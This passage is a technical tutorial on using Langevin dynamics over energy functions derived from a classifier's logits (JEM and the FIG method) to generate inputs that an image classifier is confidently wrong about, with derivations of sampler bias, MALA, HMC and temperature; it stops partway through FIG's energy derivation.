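# Langevin sampling from energy-based models to generate hard out-of-distribution examples

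## Why a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike its training data

Langevin sampling from energy-based models can find inputs about which an image classifier is confidently wrong. An energy-based model is a probability distribution defined by an energy function, which assigns a number to every input. Inputs with lower energy are more probable. Langevin dynamics draws samples from this distribution by moving an input toward lower energy in many small steps, adding random noise at each step. If the energy is low wherever a classifier is confident, the steps tend to end at inputs the classifier is confident about, many of which belong to none of its classes. Researchers then train the classifier to be less confident about such inputs.

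An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another one. In practice, OOD usually means a picture of something outside the classifier's classes, such as an airplane given to a classifier that sorts cats from dogs.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for an input x, one per class. These scores, $f_1(x)$ to $f_K(x)$, are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

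$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

The classifier's confidence is the largest of the class probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. The entropy $H(x) = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\log p(y \mid x)$ measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It is close to 0 when one class has nearly all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

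Suppose a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, outputs logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The confidence is the largest probability, 0.936, and the entropy is 0.27, against a maximum of 1.10. Adding 100 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 doubles those differences and raises the confidence to 0.997. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute many confident errors to the exponential, because a small change in one logit can change the probabilities substantially and near-uniform outputs are rare. The classifier also has no "none of these" class, so even for a picture of a teapot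 it has to divide all the probability among cat, dog and truck.

### What training leaves open

Training lowers the average of $-\log p(y \mid x)$ over a set of labelled ID pictures. This objective doesn't favour any particular answer on a picture from outside that distribution, so the classifier's answer there depends on whatever features it learned to separate the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the cat-dog classifier. An airplane may contain the features that tell cats from dogs, and the classifier will then label it confidently although it looks like neither. Softmax probabilities express uncertainty about which known label fits, not about whether any label fits. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs, the network's internal features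 for dogs were mixed in with those for cats, because the training task did not require it to separate the two.

Confident errors of this sort are easy to produce. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and measured an average confidence of 91%. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) reports that a classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, assigned a confidence of 0.99 to a photograph of a house number from the SVHN dataset. The problem persists in more recent work. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured an average confidence of 84% on SVHN from an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier.

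Confidence still carries some information. Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that it tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on correctly classified ID inputs, even when it is far too high.

### Far from the data, confidence tends to 1

A large family of neural networks provably becomes highly confident far from the training data. A network made of linear layers, pooling and ReLUs, which compute max(0, t), is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this fact to analyze what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, which moves it along a ray from the origin. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are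 only finitely many regions, so the ray eventually stays in one. From then on, logit k equals $\alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$, which is linear in α with slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others therefore grows linearly with α, and because softmax exponentiates these gaps, the confidence tends to 1.

A classifier can become almost certain of a class when its input is scaled up, whatever the input depicts. Suppose that scaling an input by α gives the two logits $f_1 = 0.5\alpha$ and $f_2 = 0.2\alpha + 1$. The gap between them is $0.3\alpha - 1$, so the probability of class 1 is $1/(1 + e^{-(0.3\alpha - 1)})$. At α = 0, class 2 is more likely, with probability 0.73. The probability of class 1 is 0.88 at α = 10 and 0.993 at α = 20, and at α = 50 it is within one millionth of 1.

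The theorem covers almost every ray. The exceptions are rays along which classes tie for the steepest slope, and these are negligible as long as no two classes have identical linear parts in a region. Dividing all logits by a constant "temperature", a common way of recalibrating a classifier, makes the slopes shallower but does not change the limit. The result is specific to the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove the opposite for radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of bumps centred on training points. Far from all the bumps, the logits approach zero and the probabilities become nearly uniform.

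Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. To test whether the problem still occurs within that range, they scaled up random noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. They then projected the results back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of these images, depending on the dataset, still received more than 95% confidence. At least for those networks, scaling up an input as in the theorem can therefore lead to confident errors on valid images too.

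In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly shifted inputs, including corrupted photographs, sketches and rotated digits. As the shift grew, the predictions usually drifted toward a single constant output, the one that would minimise the training loss for a network that ignored its input. For a classifier, this output is the frequency of each class in the training set. It typically has high entropy and low confidence, which seems to contradict the account above. Kang and colleagues argue that the drift happens because OOD inputs tend to produce smaller internal representations, so the network's constant terms dominate the result.

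The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues let the scale of the input grow without limit, which doesn't happen when a digit is rotated or an object is drawn as a sketch. Kang and colleagues report an average trend, which has exceptions, including adversarial inputs optimised against the network. A network may well have low confidence on most strange photographs and still make confident errors that can be found by following the gradient. This is a reason to search for such errors rather than wait for them to occur.

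### Measuring detection

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether each input is in-distribution or OOD. A detector gives each input a score, higher for inputs that seem more in-distribution, and accepts those above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed.

Detector quality is often measured by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ID input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

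The same detector can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Using confidence alone as the score, Liu and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.9% for a CIFAR-10 classifier over six OOD datasets, but the average FPR95 was 51%, meaning that the detector accepted about half of the OOD images as in-distribution. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes, Li and colleagues tested 14 models with several scores computed from logits and found an average FPR95 above 60%.

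### Two meanings of "hard"

Researchers call an OOD input hard either because the classifier is highly confident about it or because it resembles a known class.

Benchmarks tend to classify OOD data by how closely it resembles the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark suite, separates near-OOD datasets, which contain new classes in a similar visual style, from far-OOD datasets, where the style clearly changes too. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the related photographs in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) adds an even closer category, "adjacent" OOD, in which the same face may appear in both the in-distribution (ID) and OOD sets with a different expression. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) likewise uses "hard" for samples that look like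 ID images. However, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), OpenOOD bases its splits on similarity for CIFAR but on how difficult detection turned out to be for ImageNet.

A classifier can be more confident on images that look less like its training data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 0.76 on the near set, CIFAR-100, and 0.80 on the far set, SVHN. Their most extreme case used noise images whose pixels they had adjusted, each by at most 0.3, to raise the classifier's confidence. These images had no visible structure in common with CIFAR-10 photographs, yet the average confidence on them was 1.000. The AUROC was 3.5%, meaning that the detector ranked nearly all of this noise above real photographs.

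An input's resemblance to the training data matters more to a classifier's confidence after the classifier has been trained to be unsure about noise. When Hein and colleagues trained a classifier this way, its confidence on SVHN fell from 0.80 to 0.33, while its confidence on CIFAR-100 hardly changed. A search guided by the classifier's confidence will find inputs that are hard in the sense that the classifier confidently misjudges them, but those inputs may not look like the known classes.

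### What noise and collected outliers can miss

The most direct repair is to show the classifier some OOD inputs during training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did this with a large collection of unrelated pictures. Their method, outlier exposure, keeps the ordinary loss on ID data and adds a second term, with weight λ, that pulls the output on each outlier x′ toward equal probabilities for all classes:

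$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ID}}[-\log p(y \mid x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{outliers}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\log p(k \mid x')\Big]$$

Training a classifier with outlier examples works well for detecting inputs from OOD datasets that were not used in training. For CIFAR-10, with web images as the outliers, average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8%.

How well outlier exposure works depends on the choice of outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other outliers. Variety also mattered, as a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved when its outliers came from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of the known classes, which a classifier should still recognise. *AOE* (2026) derives a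 related side effect, that the uniform target shrinks the differences between logits.

A fixed set of outliers is also not chosen for the particular classifier being trained. It lowers confidence around its members, but the classifier's worst errors may lie elsewhere. Hein and colleagues found that training a CIFAR-10 classifier on plain noise cut its average confidence on fresh noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. On noise adjusted to raise confidence, the average was still 0.985. Tang and colleagues found a similar gap after training on real outliers, with a CIFAR-10 classifier averaging 0.10 on noise and 0.91 on adjusted noise. Hein and colleagues closed most of their gap by searching near a noise image at each training step for the most confident input and penalising the classifier's confidence on it. This lowered average confidence on adjusted noise to 0.112,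 but confidence on CIFAR-100 images stayed at 0.76.

Generated outliers are not inherently better than collected ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tried outliers from a generative adversarial network, a generator that trains alongside the classifier, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 88.1% to 89.6%. Further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%. The reason to generate outliers is to target a particular classifier's errors, and there is some evidence that these errors are specific to that classifier. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, found that detection generally got worse when the samples used to repair one network came from a network with a different architecture.

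### The procedure in four steps

Zhao and colleagues call their method FIG, for "fine-tuning discriminators by implicit generators". A discriminator here is a classifier, and FIG starts from one that has already finished its ordinary training.

1. Define an energy. The logits supply a function of the input that is meant to be low where the entropy of the classifier's output is low, and so where its confidence is high. No second network is needed.
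2. Run chains. A chain is one run of the sampler. It begins at an image of uniform random noise and changes the pixels step by step, following the energy downhill with fresh noise each time.
3. Stop. In theory a chain needs unlimited steps to produce a true sample from the distribution. Zhao and colleagues stop when the confidence levels off, which they report happens within 10 to 100 steps.
4. Train on the result. The classifier continues its ordinary training on ID data, with an added penalty for low entropy on the generated images. Zhao and colleagues assume that most of these images are OOD, on the grounds that the known classes are few and the samples diverse. Each update changes where the confident errors lie, so the next batch of chains runs on the updated classifier.

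## How Langevin dynamics draws samples from an energy function

The chains in FIG use Langevin dynamics, which requires only the gradient of the energy, so it works the same way whatever the energy measures.

### Energy-based models and the partition function

An energy-based model (EBM) turns an energy function E into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int e^{-E(x)}\,dx$$

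The partition function, Z, is a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. Almost any function can serve as the energy, including a neural network with a single output, as long as Z is finite (Song and Kingma, 2021, *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*). This condition is easy to meet for images, because pixel values lie in a bounded range, where a continuous energy function cannot become infinite.

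The density p depends only on differences in energy. Adding 5 to the energy everywhere shrinks $e^{-E(x)}$ and Z by the same factor and leaves p unchanged. The ratio of two densities is $p(a)/p(b) = e^{E(b)-E(a)}$, so an input whose energy is lower by 1 is 2.7 times as probable, and one whose energy is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable. Because the total probability is fixed, lowering the energy in one region also takes probability away from the rest, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes.

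Z is the obstacle to direct sampling. If x were one-dimensional, one could evaluate $e^{-E(x)}$ on a fine grid, divide by the sum, and pick a grid point with the resulting probabilities. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), and a grid with only two values for each number would have about $10^{925}$ points. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) states that for most energy functions, one cannot even estimate Z reliably. Without Z, one can compute how much more probable one image is than another, but not what share of the total probability a region holds, which a direct sampler would need.

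The gradient of the log density avoids the problem. Taking logarithms gives $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. The last term is the same for every x, so its gradient with respect to x is zero:

$$\nabla \log p(x) = -\nabla E(x)$$

*Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) describes this gradient, known as the score, as an arrow that points toward higher density. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the score is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$, which points toward the mean and gets longer with distance from it. When E is a neural network, backpropagation computes the score in one backward pass, as in training, except that it differentiates with respect to the pixels and keeps the weights fixed.

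### The update rule

Langevin dynamics starts from some input $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla E(x_k) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, z_k$$

where ε is the step size and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every coordinate. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, wrote the rule in this form for images. Other authors scale it differently. The ε of Song and Kingma is the square root of the one here, and many mathematical texts use a step h equal to ε/2.

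The gradient term, or drift, moves x downhill in energy. The noise term moves it in a random direction and can take it uphill. Suppose $E(x) = x^2/2$, whose gradient is x, and ε = 0.1. From x = 2, the drift is −0.05 × 2 = −0.1. If the random draw is z = 0.5, the noise adds 0.316 × 0.5 = 0.158, and the new value is 2.058. This step goes uphill, although the average step from x = 2 goes downhill.

In a single small step, the noise is usually much larger than the drift, because √ε shrinks more slowly than ε. But the drift accumulates faster. Over n steps with a nearly constant gradient, the drifts add up to n(ε/2) times the gradient, while the random moves partly cancel and typically total only √(nε). With ε = 0.01 and a gradient of 1, one step has a drift of 0.005 and a typical random move of 0.1. After 100 steps, the totals are much closer, at 0.5 and 1.

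Both terms are necessary. Without noise, the rule is gradient descent, which stops at a local minimum of the energy. Removing the gradient instead leaves a random walk that spreads out forever. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) illustrates the difference between optimizing and sampling with a distribution that has two separate peaks, each holding half the probability. An optimizer succeeds if it returns either peak, but a sampler has to visit both equally often.

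### Why the distribution settles at exp(−E)

The particular pairing of ε/2 with √ε makes $e^{-E(x)}/Z$ the long-run distribution of x. This is easiest to see in the limit of infinitely small steps, where the update becomes a continuous-time equation, the Langevin diffusion:

$$dX_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla E(X_t)\,dt + dW_t$$

Here $dW_t$ is the noise added during a short time dt, with variance dt, and one step of size ε corresponds to a time of ε. A single path of this equation is random, but the density q(x, t) of the positions of a huge number of independent chains changes deterministically. The Fokker–Planck equation describes that change, and deriving it in one dimension takes four steps.

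1. Chains don't appear or vanish, so the density at a point can change only because chains flow in or out. If J(x) is the net flow to the right past x per unit of time, then $\partial q/\partial t = -\partial J/\partial x$.
2. The drift moves every chain at x with velocity $-\tfrac{1}{2}E'(x)$. It contributes a flow of velocity times density, $-\tfrac{1}{2}E'(x)\,q(x)$.
3. The noise is as likely to move a chain left as right, but more chains cross from the crowded side than from the sparse side. Treat the noise during dt as a jump of √dt in either direction. Half the chains within √dt to the left of x jump across it to the right, and half of those within √dt to the right jump across it to the left. The densities on the two sides differ by about √dt times the slope q′(x), so the net flow per unit of time is $-\tfrac{1}{2}q'(x)$.
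4. Adding the two flows gives $J = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(E'q + q'\right)$, and therefore

$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\left(E'(x)\,q + \frac{\partial q}{\partial x}\right)$$

If $q = e^{-E}/Z$, its slope is $q' = -E'q$, so the bracket is zero at every x. The downhill flow from the drift exactly cancels the outward flow from the noise, so the density does not change. The same cancellation occurs in higher dimensions, with gradients and divergences in place of the derivatives.

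This makes $e^{-E}/Z$ a stationary distribution, meaning that chains that already have it will keep it. Lu cautions that stationarity is not convergence. A rule that never moves x at all leaves every distribution unchanged and yet never gets anywhere. For the Langevin diffusion, a further calculation in Lu's notes supplies what is missing. It tracks the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and p, which is the average of log(q/p) over positions drawn from q and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the time units used here,

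$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{2}\int q\,\left\|\nabla \log\frac{q}{p}\right\|^2 dx$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence never increases. If the curvature of E is at least m > 0 everywhere, the divergence shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$. For example, when $E = x^2/2$, chains that all start at x = 5 are normally distributed at time t, with mean $5e^{-t/2}$ and variance $1 - e^{-t}$. By t = 10 the mean is 0.03 and the variance is 1 to within one part in 20,000. The energy of a neural network typically has many separate valleys, so this rate is not guaranteed, and a chain may stay in one valley for a very long time.

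### The error from finite steps

A computer has to take steps of some positive size, and the resulting chain does not settle at exactly $e^{-E}/Z$. The chain is known as the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Lu and Chok (2026), in *From Continuous Dynamics to Practical Gradient-Based Samplers*, both work out its error for $E = x^2/2$, where the correct answer is a Gaussian with variance 1. The update is then

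$$x_{k+1} = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)x_k + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z_k$$

If the chain has settled, $x_k$ and $x_{k+1}$ have the same variance v. Multiplying by (1 − ε/2) scales the variance by the square of that factor, and the noise adds ε, so

$$v = \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2 v + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v = \frac{1}{1 - \varepsilon/4}$$

The factor 1 − ε/2 is also the correlation between one value and the next once the chain has settled.

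| Step size ε | Factor 1 − ε/2 | Variance the chain settles at (correct: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.026 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | −1 | none: the variance grows without limit |

The samples are always too spread out. At ε = 4, each step flips the sign of x and adds more noise, so the variance rises by 4 per step, and above ε = 4 it grows exponentially. In the row for ε = 2, each value is independent of the last, which is the best mixing possible, but the distribution has twice the correct variance. Running the chain for longer doesn't correct this, because it only brings the chain closer to its own limiting distribution, which gets closer to the target only when ε is smaller.

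With smaller steps, the chain takes more steps to produce a nearly independent sample. At ε = 0.1, the correlation with the starting value takes about 45 steps to fall to 0.1, compared with four steps at ε = 1. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) therefore describes the step size, for a fixed amount of computation, as a compromise between bias and the random error that comes from having fewer effectively independent samples.

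Steeper energies need smaller steps. For $E = ax^2/2$, where a is the curvature, the chain is stable only if the step size ε is below 4/a. When several coordinates share one step size, the steepest one limits it for all of them. With curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, ε must stay below 0.04, so each step removes less than 2% of the distance to the minimum in the gentler direction.

The error also adds up over coordinates. *Rapid Convergence of the Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (2019) gives a formula for the KL divergence between the chain's limit and a Gaussian target, which is proportional to the number of dimensions. For variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula yields 0.00016 in one dimension and 0.50 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Each pixel's distribution is still almost exactly right, and the error shows only in quantities that combine many pixels, such as the total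 energy. According to *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions* (2024), which covers a wider class of distributions, the step size may not need to shrink much with dimension if the quantities of interest depend on only a few coordinates.

The Leimkuhler–Matthews scheme, which Chok recommends for unadjusted samplers, also reduces the bias with little extra computation. It replaces $z_k$ with the average of the current and previous noise, $(z_k + z_{k-1})/2$, so successive noise terms overlap. For $E = x^2/2$, the variance is then exactly 1 for every ε below 4. Some bias remains for other energies.

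### Accepting or rejecting each step

The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes the bias for any energy. It treats the Langevin update as a proposal y and accepts it with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{p(y)\,g(x \mid y)}{p(x)\,g(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where g(y | x) is the density with which the update proposes y from x, a Gaussian with mean $x - (\varepsilon/2)\nabla E(x)$ and variance ε. After a rejection the chain stays at x for that step. The ratio p(y)/p(x) equals $e^{E(x)-E(y)}$, so the partition function is again unnecessary.

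The acceptance rule leaves p unchanged for any step size because it balances every move with its reverse. In a large population of chains distributed according to p, chains move from x to y at a rate of p(x) g(y | x) times the acceptance probability. This product equals the smaller of p(x) g(y | x) and p(y) g(x | y), which is the same when x and y are swapped, so chains move from y to x at the same rate.

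In the running example with ε = 1, suppose the chain is at 0 and the proposal is 2. The target density at 2 is $e^{-2}$ times the density at 0. The update from 0 has mean 0 and proposes 2 with density proportional to $e^{-2}$, while the update from 2 has mean 1 and proposes 0 with density proportional to $e^{-0.5}$. The acceptance ratio is $e^{-2} \times e^{-0.5}/e^{-2} = e^{-0.5}$, so the chain accepts the move with probability 0.61. It always accepts the reverse move, from 2 to 0. Rejecting some outward moves and no inward ones reduces the variance from 1.33 to 1.

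MALA settles at exactly the target distribution, but this doesn't guarantee that it gets there quickly. If the step is too large, most proposals fail and the chain hardly moves. In high dimension, MALA is most efficient when it accepts about 57.4% of its proposals, according to *Metropolis-adjusted interacting particle sampling* (2023). Its theoretical guarantees are much better than those for the unadjusted chain, at least for energies that curve upward everywhere. In the bounds Lu collects, the number of steps the unadjusted chain needs grows in proportion to the dimension and to the inverse of the permitted KL divergence. For MALA, the number grows with the square root of the dimension and only logarithmically with the required accuracy, if the chain starts from a distribution fairly close to the target.

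Song and Kingma consider the discretisation error typically negligible, and the Metropolis step can correct it when it is not. Chok advises skipping the correction when the extra computation outweighs the harm from the bias. That harm is probably small in a search for a classifier's confident errors, because an input that fools the classifier is useful even if the sampler doesn't draw it with exactly the right frequency. Instability at large step sizes and the balance between drift and noise matter more in practice.

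### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Langevin dynamics moves by a random walk, since each step draws new noise and does not carry over the direction of the last one. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives x a momentum r, so x moves like a ball rolling over the energy surface. The total energy is $H(x, r) = E(x) + \|r\|^2/2$, the sum of potential and kinetic energy. In each round, HMC draws a random momentum, follows the motion for a while, and takes the end point as its proposal.

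A computer follows the motion in small "leapfrog" steps of size δ:

$$r_{\text{half}} = r - \frac{\delta}{2}\nabla E(x), \qquad x' = x + \delta\, r_{\text{half}}, \qquad r' = r_{\text{half}} - \frac{\delta}{2}\nabla E(x')$$

Exact motion would conserve H, so any change in H is numerical error. HMC corrects for this error by accepting the end point with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{start}} - H_{\text{end}}})$.

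With only one leapfrog step per round, substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$x' = x - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\nabla E(x) + \delta\, r$$

Because r is fresh Gaussian noise, this is the Langevin update with ε = δ², and the acceptance rule becomes that of MALA. Langevin dynamics is HMC with a new momentum after every step. Longer trajectories move x farther in the same number of steps because they keep going in one direction. On a flat stretch of the energy surface, 100 leapfrog steps with the same momentum move x about 100δ in each coordinate, while 100 Langevin steps move it about 10δ.

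Trajectories can also be too long. For a standard Gaussian, Chok shows that exact motion for a time T takes x to $x\cos T + r\sin T$. At T = π/2 the result is r, an independent sample, but at T = π it is −x and at T = 2π it is x again. Trajectory length is therefore an additional setting to tune in HMC, although a variant called the No-U-Turn Sampler chooses it automatically by stopping when the trajectory begins to double back. Du and Mordatch thought HMC might be more efficient for image EBMs, but they used Langevin dynamics because they found it more stable.

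### The ratio of drift to noise sets a temperature

Many implementations choose the size of the drift and the size of the noise independently. The update is then

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - h\,\nabla E(x_k) + s\,z_k$$

with two free numbers, h and s. To find what this chain samples from, compare it with the standard update for a rescaled energy βE, which has drift $-(\varepsilon/2)\beta\nabla E$ and noise $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,z$. The noise terms match if ε = s². The drift terms then match if h = s²β/2, so β = 2h/s². For small steps the chain therefore approximately targets

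$$p_\beta(x) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{2h}{s^2}\,E(x)\right)$$

In physics β is the inverse temperature, and the effective temperature is 1/β = s²/(2h). The standard update has h = ε/2 and s = √ε, which gives a temperature of 1.

For a fixed h, the temperature is proportional to the square of the noise scale s. With h = 0.05 and s = 0.316, the temperature is 1. Cutting s to 0.0316 lowers it to 0.01, which multiplies the effect of every energy difference on log-probability by 100. An input whose energy is 0.1 lower than another's is 1.1 times as probable at temperature 1 and 22,000 times as probable at temperature 0.01. The energy minima stay in place, but the distribution concentrates around the deepest ones, and the barriers between them become harder to cross. With no noise, the sampler is ordinary gradient descent.

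Temperature and discretisation are separate effects. For $E = x^2/2$ the chain settles at a variance of exactly

$$\frac{s^2}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1 - h/2}$$

The first factor is the temperature. The second is the bias from finite steps, which depends only on h, so reducing the noise does not stabilize an unstable chain.

Practitioners usually use much less noise than the standard ratio requires because, as Grathwohl and colleagues explain, a drift large enough to make progress in a reasonable number of steps comes with noise that overwhelms the gradient. They describe the result as no longer a valid sampler. It does not sample from $e^{-E}/Z$, but the formula above shows that it approximately samples from a much colder distribution with the same energy function, as long as h is small compared with 1 divided by the curvature of the energy. A colder distribution may even be preferable for finding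 confident errors, since it puts more weight on the inputs with the lowest energy, though the samples would be less varied. However, the formula describes where a chain would eventually settle, and a short chain may stop long before that.

### "Stochastic gradient" Langevin dynamics

Papers on image EBMs, including that of Grathwohl and colleagues, often call their sampler stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The name comes from Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, where it meant something different. Welling and Teh were sampling the parameters θ of a model, given a dataset of N items. The exact gradient is a sum over all N items, which is expensive, so they estimated it from a small random batch of n items:

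$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\varepsilon_t}{2}\left(\nabla \log p(\theta_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \log p(x_i \mid \theta_t)\right) + \sqrt{\varepsilon_t}\,z_t$$

Here p(θ) is the prior distribution of the parameters. The added noise has variance $\varepsilon_t$, while the error from using a batch contributes variance proportional to $\varepsilon_t^2$, so the batch error shrinks faster as the step size falls. Welling and Teh therefore decreased the step size toward zero, so that the batch error eventually becomes negligible compared with the added noise, but slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes is infinite. The discretisation error also vanishes as the step size falls. They used this to justify omitting the Metropolis test, which would have required a pass through the whole dataset at every step.

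When the sampler changes an image instead, the network's weights are fixed and the energy depends only on that image. Backpropagation gives the exact gradient, and the only randomness is the noise the sampler adds. This does not hold if the network itself behaves randomly or if the images in a batch influence one another's outputs. Batch normalization creates such influence during training because it rescales the network's internal values using averages over the current batch. Grathwohl and colleagues removed it from their early experiments to make the outputs deterministic, and later found that training also worked with it.

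The original argument for omitting the Metropolis test does not apply to images either. Computing an image's energy takes one pass through the network rather than a pass through a dataset, and running a sampler with a fixed step size for longer does not remove its discretisation error.

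## Turning a classifier into an energy function that favours confident inputs

The energy determines which inputs the Langevin chains move toward. The joint energy-based model (JEM) and FIG both build an energy from a classifier's logits, but neither energy measures confidence, and both can be very low at inputs where the classifier is completely unsure. Chains that follow FIG's energy have still reached inputs where the classifier is confident, probably because of how training shapes the logits.

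### JEM's energy

Grathwohl and colleagues start with pairs of an input and a label. They take the energy of a pair to be minus the label's logit:

$$E(x, y) = -f_y(x), \qquad p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

Summing over the labels gives the density of the input alone, and the corresponding energy is JEM's:

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad E_{\mathrm{JEM}}(x) = -\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$$

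Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives back the softmax probabilities, so this interpretation of the logits leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. It needs no new parameters and works for any classifier that ends in a softmax.

JEM's energy is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. With K classes, that logarithm is at least the largest logit and at most log K above it, so the energy is roughly minus the largest logit. For the cat, dog and truck classifier with logits 4, 1 and 0, the energy is −4.07. Adding 100 to every logit lowers the energy to −104.07 but doesn't change the confidence. JEM uses the overall level of the logits, which the softmax ignores, to encode how probable the input is.

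An identity that Liu and colleagues derived shows how energy and confidence are related:

$$\log \max_y p(y \mid x) = E_{\mathrm{JEM}}(x) + \max_y f_y(x)$$

A CIFAR-10 classifier gave a house number a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11, while a CIFAR-10 photograph received a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19. This difference in energy helps detection because it separates two images that the confidence does not. It is a drawback in a search, however, because a sampler would give the photograph $e^{4.08}$, or about 59, times the probability of the house number, although their confidences are almost equal.

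Grathwohl and colleagues trained networks to raise both p(x) on the training images and the probability of the correct label, so that the density would fit the data. An ordinary classifier is trained only to predict the label, so its density need not resemble the data at all. Even in their CIFAR-10 network, selecting generated samples by density gave different results from selecting them by class probability. The 100 samples with the highest density were all cars. Keeping the samples with the highest class probability improved the usual image-quality scores, but keeping those with the highest density did not necessarily do so.

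### How FIG arrives at its energy

Zhao and colleagues object to JEM's energy for this purpose because its samples need not be confident. They begin with the entropy H(x) of the classifier's output instead, and ask for a density proportional to

$$G(x) = c - H(x), \qquad c \ge \log K$$

The constant c keeps G from becoming negative, since the entropy can be as high as log K. As intended, G is largest where the classifier is most confident. Zhao and colleagues then replace G with an upper bound in several steps, writing $h = \sum_y e^{f_y}$ for the sum in the softmax denominator.

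1. Substituting the softmax formula into the entropy gives $G = \frac{1}{h}\sum_y f_y e^{f_y} + \log\frac{e^c}{h}$.
2. For any positive u, log u is at most u/e. Applying this to the last term gives $G \le \frac{1}{h}\left(\sum_y f_y e^{f_y} + e^{c-1}\right)$.
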